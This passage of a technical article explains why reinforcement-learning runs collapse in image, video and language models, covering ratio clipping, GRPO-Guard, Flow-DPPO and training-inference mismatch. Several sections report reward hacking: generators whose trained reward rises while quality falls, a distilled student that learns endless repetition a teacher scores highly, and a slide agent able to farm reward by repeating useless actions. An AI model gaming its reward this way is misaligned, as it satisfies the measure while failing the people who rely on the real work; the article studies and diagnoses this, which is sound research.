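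The result seems to contradict WorldCompass, in which an action reward alone wrecked the picture. One difference is that small visual faults can lower RLIR's reward, whereas WorldCompass's action reward only requires that the camera's path be recoverable. When Ye and colleagues retouched a frame to remove only the cracks in a tree trunk that a player was chopping, RLIR's judging network inferred the wrong action. RLIR's objective also includes a KL penalty, and about 1,000 training samples were enough, so the model had less opportunity to drift from its starting point.

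The video lengths differ even more. In RLIR, Ye and colleagues trained and tested on 16-frame videos, the length of a single clip in WorldCompass. Errors have little time to build up in a video that short, so RLIR's results are evidence about action following but not about long-range stability.

### Noise, blur, drift and stillness

Only one of these six studies reports that videos turned into literal visual noise, and it used no reinforcement learning:

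| System | Source | Reinforcement learning | Faults described |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | Hu and colleagues | No | Visual noise, usually brief; drift under teacher forcing |
| Ctrl-World, before and after training | Bardhan and colleagues | Yes | Blur, dissolving objects, a robot arm that loses its shape |
| WorldCompass | Wang and colleagues | Yes | Near-stillness, poor pictures, cumulative loss of quality, collapse of an unspecified kind |
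| DreamX-World | *DreamX-World 1.0* | Yes | Drift in style and colour, visible artifacts |
| Astrolabe | Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Static frames, artifacts, unnatural motion |
| RLIR | Ye and colleagues | Yes | Local blur during fast movement, before training |

Noise in a long video is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning went wrong. Reinforcement learning can still cause such noise, as when NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 developed noise textures late in a Flow-GRPO run.

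A developer can separate the two causes by having the original and the trained generator each make one clip, with the same real footage as history. If the trained generator's clip is worse, training has damaged the weights. If both clips are good and only the long videos fail, the errors are accumulating. This test would miss a slight bias, such as the extra 2% of colour, so the developer also needs to run both generators at full length from the same starting frame and compare how fast they decline.

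## When a long training run breaks down

Training can gradually damage a generator's weights, and a long run can fail in two ways. The score may keep rising while quality falls, which is reward hacking, or the score itself may crash because the generator no longer does even what the reward measures. Hong and colleagues' HPS run seems to have gone from reward hacking to a crash, as its measures collapsed soon after 1,200 steps.

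During training, developers usually track the reward, some held-out measures, the KL divergence, the entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs) and the size of the gradient, which reflects how strongly each batch pushes on the weights.

| Curve | Score rises while quality falls | Score crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Keeps rising or stays high | Falls, sometimes with a partial recovery on the way |
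| Held-out measures | Often rise at first, then fall | Fall along with the reward |
| KL divergence | Usually grows, but can level off while the damage continues | Can stay flat until the reward has already fallen |
| Entropy | Tends to fall as outputs become alike | Can shoot up as outputs turn into random tokens |
| Gradient size | Can look normal | Often spikes, though sometimes late |

Only the held-out measures fall in both cases. The entropy of the individual steps is no help with Flow-GRPO and similar methods, because each step is drawn from a Gaussian whose variance the sampler fixes, so the entropy stays the same whatever the network learns.

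### Why clipping fails to restrain flow models

Clipping is meant to stop a step from influencing the update once its importance ratio moves too far from 1. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues found that the ratios in Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO average below 1, so the upper limit hardly ever applies.

The reason lies in the formula for the ratio. Let d be the distance and direction in which an update has moved the centre of a step's bell curve, s the width of the curve, and ε the random kick that produced the step. Then

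log ρ = d·ε/s − ‖d‖²/(2s²)

The first term is random and averages zero. The second is never positive, so the log ratio is negative on average and becomes more negative as the generator moves.

Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 and the ratios vary around their centre with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the centre at 1, about 2.3% of ratios lie above the upper limit and 2.3% below the lower one. With the centre at 0.9, only 0.13% lie above the upper limit, while 16% lie below the lower one. The upper limit then rarely stops training from reinforcing high-scoring images, including any that exploit the reward, while the lower limit often cuts off the push away from low-scoring images.

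The real ratios are much closer to 1, mostly within 0.001, and the limits in the Flow-GRPO runs were only 0.0001 away from 1. The runs still showed the same pattern, in which no ratios rose above the upper limit and many fell below the lower one, but only at the last step.

The average log-ratio is minus the KL divergence in both flow models and language models, although Wang, Liang and colleagues present the shift as a difference between the two. The typical ratio falls below 1, but the plain average of true importance ratios is exactly 1 for any model, because a few large ratios balance many small ones. The measured average could still be below 1 if the software averages log-probabilities over all the numbers in an image instead of adding them up, which would also explain why the ratios are so close to 1.

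The ratios also vary most at low noise levels, because the random term has a standard deviation of ‖d‖/s and s is smallest near the end of generation. A single pair of limits therefore clips the late steps often but almost never clips the early steps, which settle the composition. Gradient size also differed about twentyfold between steps.

GRPO-Guard corrects both the centre and the spread:

log ρ_new = s·( log ρ + ‖d‖²/(2s²) ) = d·ε

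The method then weights each step's loss by 1/Δt, which reduces the differences in gradient size to about 2.5-fold.

In the original runs, the gold score fell from around the middle of training while the trained reward kept rising. With GRPO-Guard the trained reward ended at nearly the same level, and the gold score was higher in every setting. Each generator had a gold score of 1 before this training:

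| Generator and original method | Training reward | Gold score, original method | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Text rendering | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text rendering | 0.96 | 1.02 |

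Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images for GenEval and for text rendering, and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard on image quality and overall. The GenEval run on Stable Diffusion, however, still ended well below 1, so the correction reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't fix a flawed reward model.

The comparison also used a lower learning rate for GRPO-Guard. Because the correction also rescales the gradient, the two rates aren't directly comparable. A separate test on text rendering supports the explanation better. Correcting only the centre of the ratios clearly reduced the fall in the gold score. Correcting the spread as well reduced it further, though the trained reward then rose a little more slowly.

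The damaged generators produced noise as well as poor compositions. The one trained with Flow-GRPO could no longer refine detail, and its images still had substantial noise and artifacts at the last steps. The one trained with DanceGRPO produced images with horizontal and vertical stripes. The reward used in training was high in both cases, so visual noise alone doesn't mean that the reward has fallen sharply.

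### Limiting the change itself

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flow-DPPO* that recentring the ratio doesn't fix the underlying problem. Clipping is supposed to limit how far the generator moves in one round of updates, but the ratio measures this movement poorly because it depends on the random noise added during sampling.

In the formula above, ‖d‖²/(2s²) is exactly the KL divergence between the old and new versions of a step. If it is 0.02, the random term has a standard deviation of 0.2, and about two thirds of ratios fall between 0.80 and 1.20. The other third fall outside those limits, so whether a step is clipped is largely a matter of chance, even though the update has changed all of these steps by the same amount.

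Flow-DPPO uses the divergence instead, which takes almost no extra computation because training already produces both predictions. It blocks a step's update when the divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would push the step further from the old generator. It never blocks updates that would bring the step back. The ratio still determines the direction of the push, so the random kick still has some influence.

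These results come from training on several rewards at once. GenEval2 is a harder successor to GenEval, and the last two columns show the KL divergence from the original generator, in thousandths:

| Training | GenEval2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval2, FLUX.2 9B | KL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | KL, FLUX.2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 25.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 46.8 | 3.81 | 0.79 |
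| GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 49.0 | 3.33 | 1.01 |
| Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 57.7 | 2.49 | 0.49 |

On Stable Diffusion, GRPO-Guard does almost as well as Flow-DPPO, so recentring and rescaling the ratio seem to be enough to get most of the gain in score. On FLUX.2, Flow-DPPO's exact divergence has a clear advantage. All these results come from automatic metrics.

Ping and colleagues also trained on GenEval2 alone and tracked three other scores on unrelated prompts. Those scores rose at first and then fell with every method, though they fell less with Flow-DPPO. Even an exact limit on each round of updates doesn't stop the generator from drifting over many rounds.

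The limit matters more when developers reuse images to save computing time. With two rounds of updates on each batch, Flow-GRPO levelled off or got worse, while Flow-DPPO kept improving. But a badly designed limit can itself cause a collapse. When Ping and colleagues removed the exception for updates that bring a step back, training collapsed because the steps that had moved furthest no longer affected the update and so were not corrected.

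### Two programs for one language model

In language models, a crash can start with a mismatch between two programs. Developers generate responses with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute the updates with separate training software. Both load the same weights, but they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

Rounding is one cause. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. The programs add numbers in different orders, and the resulting discrepancies pass through many layers.

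Some designs make the mismatch worse. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and a small difference can change which ones are used. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, found that these choices differed notably between generation and training, and describe the instability as severe enough to cause collapse. Number formats also affect the mismatch. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that in mixture-of-experts models it grows with model size when generation uses 8-bit numbers and training uses 16-bit ones.

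Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) connected the mismatch to collapse after four failed runs. They were training Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO to solve problems over several turns using tools. After a period of stable learning, the gradients exploded and the model collapsed. The usual fixes didn't work. Runs with a single update per batch also failed, so reusing old responses couldn't fully explain the collapse. These runs gave strong reason to suspect the mismatch, but didn't isolate its effect, and the researchers have since limited their article's claims to the runs that support them.

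A later study, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), isolated it with VeXact, generation software that uses the same model code as the training software and always adds numbers in the same order, so the probabilities match to the last bit. Using REINFORCE, a simple method that takes one update per batch and has no clipping, the researchers first compared VeXact with vLLM.

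Two training runs of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model differed only in their generation software. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving, to a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. The mismatch alone was therefore enough to ruin the vLLM run. Smaller models trained with GRPO gave the same result across three random seeds and in a second model family.

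### A collapse that the KL curve missed

In GRPO, the denominator of the importance ratio is each token's probability under the model that generated it. The training software can recompute this probability or use the value that the generation software recorded. In the VeXact experiments on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the runs using these two methods both broke down, while the reward with VeXact stayed near 0.93.

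With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps and then partly recovered. It dropped again after step 1,610 and was close to zero by step 1,665. With recorded probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there, without large spikes in the loss.

In the recomputed run, estimates of the KL divergence between successive versions of the model stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward had already halved. The large gradient spike also came after the reward fell. The KL estimates did not reflect the problem because they compared only probabilities computed by the training software, leaving out those from the software that generated the text. A developer can catch this kind of error by tracking the largest gap between the two programs' log probabilities for any single token. In one of the small-model runs, the average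 gap was small in every batch, but the largest was often near 1, which means one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

Recorded probabilities fix the denominator, but the training software still computes the numerator and the gradient. An update can therefore raise a token's probability in the training software but lower it in the generation software. In the first ten steps of a test on school mathematics, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

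### How one token can spoil a run

*LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a model that handles text, images and sound as tokens, reports that a breakdown often starts with one or a few tokens. The generation software might give such a token a probability above 0.4 when the training software gives it only 0.01. For the other tokens in the same response, the two probabilities typically differ by about 0.001.

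Everything the model writes after the odd token depends on it, so the rest of the response can turn into garbled text. The token also has an outsized effect on the update, because the gradient for a token's own output score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability in the training software. At p = 0.01 the gradient is about 990 times as large as at p = 0.999, a typical value for a routine word.

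If a garbled response happens to score above its group's average, training makes its tokens more likely. The next batch then contains more garbled text, and the cycle repeats. In the LongCat runs, entropy, gradient size and the mismatch rose together, and the reward eventually fell. Longer responses are more likely to contain a bad token. If one token in 100,000 goes wrong, the chance is 1% for a response of 1,000 tokens and 18% for one of 20,000.

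This happened when the team trained the model to answer questions about images, so the noise was meaningless text tokens. They report no such explosion from training it to generate images. None of these mismatch studies tested diffusion or flow models, so it is unclear how far the problem applies to them.

A common correction, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its two probabilities, up to a cap. The LongCat team found that this correction and a related one delayed the explosion by only a few steps. The reason may be that the correction would reduce the odd token's contribution to 0.01/0.4, or 2.5%, but could leave the garbled text after it at nearly full weight.

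Corrections that average over a whole response can also fail, because one extreme ratio barely changes the average. A single ratio of 0.025 among 999 ratios of 1 gives a geometric mean of 0.996. Multiplying the ratios instead removes the bias in theory, but Li and Liu (2025) show that the variance can grow exponentially with the length of the response. If each token multiplied the variance by 1.001, the variance would grow 2.7-fold over 1,000 tokens and about 3,000-fold over 8,000.

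The LongCat team therefore discards an entire response if the two programs' probabilities for any one token differ by more than a set amount. It also discards responses whose entropy is unusually high for their batch. The entropy filter compares each response with the batch average, so its threshold rises if the whole batch becomes noisier. The filter on token probabilities doesn't have this problem because its threshold is fixed.

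In the VeXact study, training that combined truncated importance sampling with discarding mismatched responses followed the VeXact curve closely. This is compatible with LongCat's less encouraging experience with truncation alone, because the combination also removes whole responses. It also sums the mismatch over each response instead of averaging it, so one extreme token still counts.

### When the teacher favours repetition

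The mismatch can ruin a run even if the reward is correct. In other runs, the reward itself favours the collapse. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied a method in which a small language model, the student, writes responses and a teacher model scores every token. The teacher acts as the reward model. Each token's advantage is

log p_teacher − log p_student

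so a token does well if the teacher finds it at least as likely as the student does.

With one teacher, a student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. With another pair, Qwen3-4B teaching Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training appeared to be just as smooth, and the loss converged normally. But the student's responses had become endless:

| Model | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the length limit | Severe repetition |
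|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher almost never writes repetitive loops, but it scores them highly. Averaged over the student's possible next tokens, the advantage is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, so it can't be above zero. The student therefore does best by writing text on which the two models' predictions match. A loop probably makes that easy, since after several repetitions any competent model can predict the next one.

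Cui and colleagues found that the flaw was visible before training. They ranked the untrained student's responses by the teacher's score. The highest-scoring tenth contained much more overlong and repetitive text, and almost none of it was correct. Checking a reward model this way takes only one batch of responses and no training.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the measure. The student became more accurate, but Cui and colleagues call it hacking because the student learned the teacher's preferences while its writing deteriorated. The final accuracy could also have been higher. Average accuracy on four test sets was 13.2% when they excluded from the update any responses that reached the length limit, and 10.2% when they did not.

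### A slide-making agent that trained for too long

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with GRPO to research topics and build slide presentations using 14 tools. After 200 steps on selected data, the model scored 33.1% higher than before training. A 1,000-step run on the full dataset ended in mode collapse, with the model stuck in a narrow pattern of behaviour. The researchers attribute the collapse to drift that accumulated without a KL penalty, since clipping limited only individual updates. The longer run also used different data, so its length may not be the only cause.

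The agent could earn reward by repeating actions that didn't improve the presentation. After each action, it received the change in the presentation's quality score, plus 0.01 if the action succeeded. Finishing the presentation earned an extra 0.1. Thirty successful actions that left the score unchanged would therefore earn 0.3, three times the bonus for finishing. The paper cites a theorem that rewarding changes in quality doesn't alter which behaviour is best, but the theorem doesn't cover these fixed bonuses.

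The group size was another risk. The model produced only two attempts per prompt, so any gap between their scores gave advantages of +1 and −1. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam put the random error in their combined score at about 0.03. With that much error, two attempts whose true quality differs by 0.01 would be ranked in the wrong order about 41% of the time, and the update would be as strong as for a large difference.

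### Which remedies prevent a breakdown

Removing the mismatch at its source has worked best so far. The runs with VeXact stayed stable for as long as the researchers continued them. VeXact's fixed order of calculation makes it somewhat slower, but matching the two programs doesn't always slow training. LMSYS found that using 8-bit numbers for both generation and training removed the mismatch caused by different number formats and made training faster. For mixture-of-experts models, developers can record which sub-networks processed each token during generation and use the same ones in training. Even when the two programs match perfectly, a model can still learn to exploit a bad reward.

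Filtering out the outputs that drive a collapse can prevent it. Excluding overlong responses let the student in Cui and colleagues' experiment recover, while the unfiltered run stayed collapsed. But the filter left only about 10% of responses in the update, and it would miss a repetitive response that stopped just short of the length limit. The experiment also lasted only 100 rounds, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) warns that masking or clipping extreme samples can itself lead to collapse in longer runs.

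A better starting point can make filtering unnecessary. Cui and colleagues began with a student already trained on example solutions. It rarely produced repetitive text, so the teacher had little of it to reinforce. The collapse did not occur, and average accuracy reached 16.4%.

Lower learning rates help more with the mismatch than with reward hacking. A smaller step doesn't change which outputs a flawed reward favours, so on its own it mostly delays hacking. The WorldCompass researchers used a low rate and few iterations only as a precaution. The mismatch, however, seems to depend on the updates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that it grows during training along with the random variation in the gradient, and the later *Beyond Precision* reports that smaller updates suppress it. Both papers recommend a learning-rate schedule. Starting with a low rate isn't enough, since the four runs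 that Liu, Li and colleagues lost all used a constant rate of one millionth.

A KL penalty can prevent some collapses, as in Wang and Yu's GenEval runs. But Cui and colleagues' student collapsed despite a penalty strength of 0.001. The original student already assigned the repetitive text quite a high probability, so moving towards it increased the penalty only a little. A stronger penalty might have worked, but it would have slowed learning. In a text-rendering comparison, Wang, Liang and colleagues found that a penalty with β = 0.04 slowed Flow-GRPO considerably. With the same penalty, GRPO-Guard achieved a higher gold score than Flow-GRPO.

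Early stopping works whenever the developer stops in time, but it gives up whatever the model could still have learned. Stopping the 30-billion-parameter vLLM run at its peak would have saved a model with an AIME score of 0.293, while the same training without the mismatch reached 0.534. It is also hard to tell from the reward when to stop. One run recovered partway and then collapsed about a thousand steps later, and in a hacked run the reward may never fall. Developers therefore need to save checkpoints regularly and choose among them using a held-out measure, preferably one that includes people looking at the outputs.
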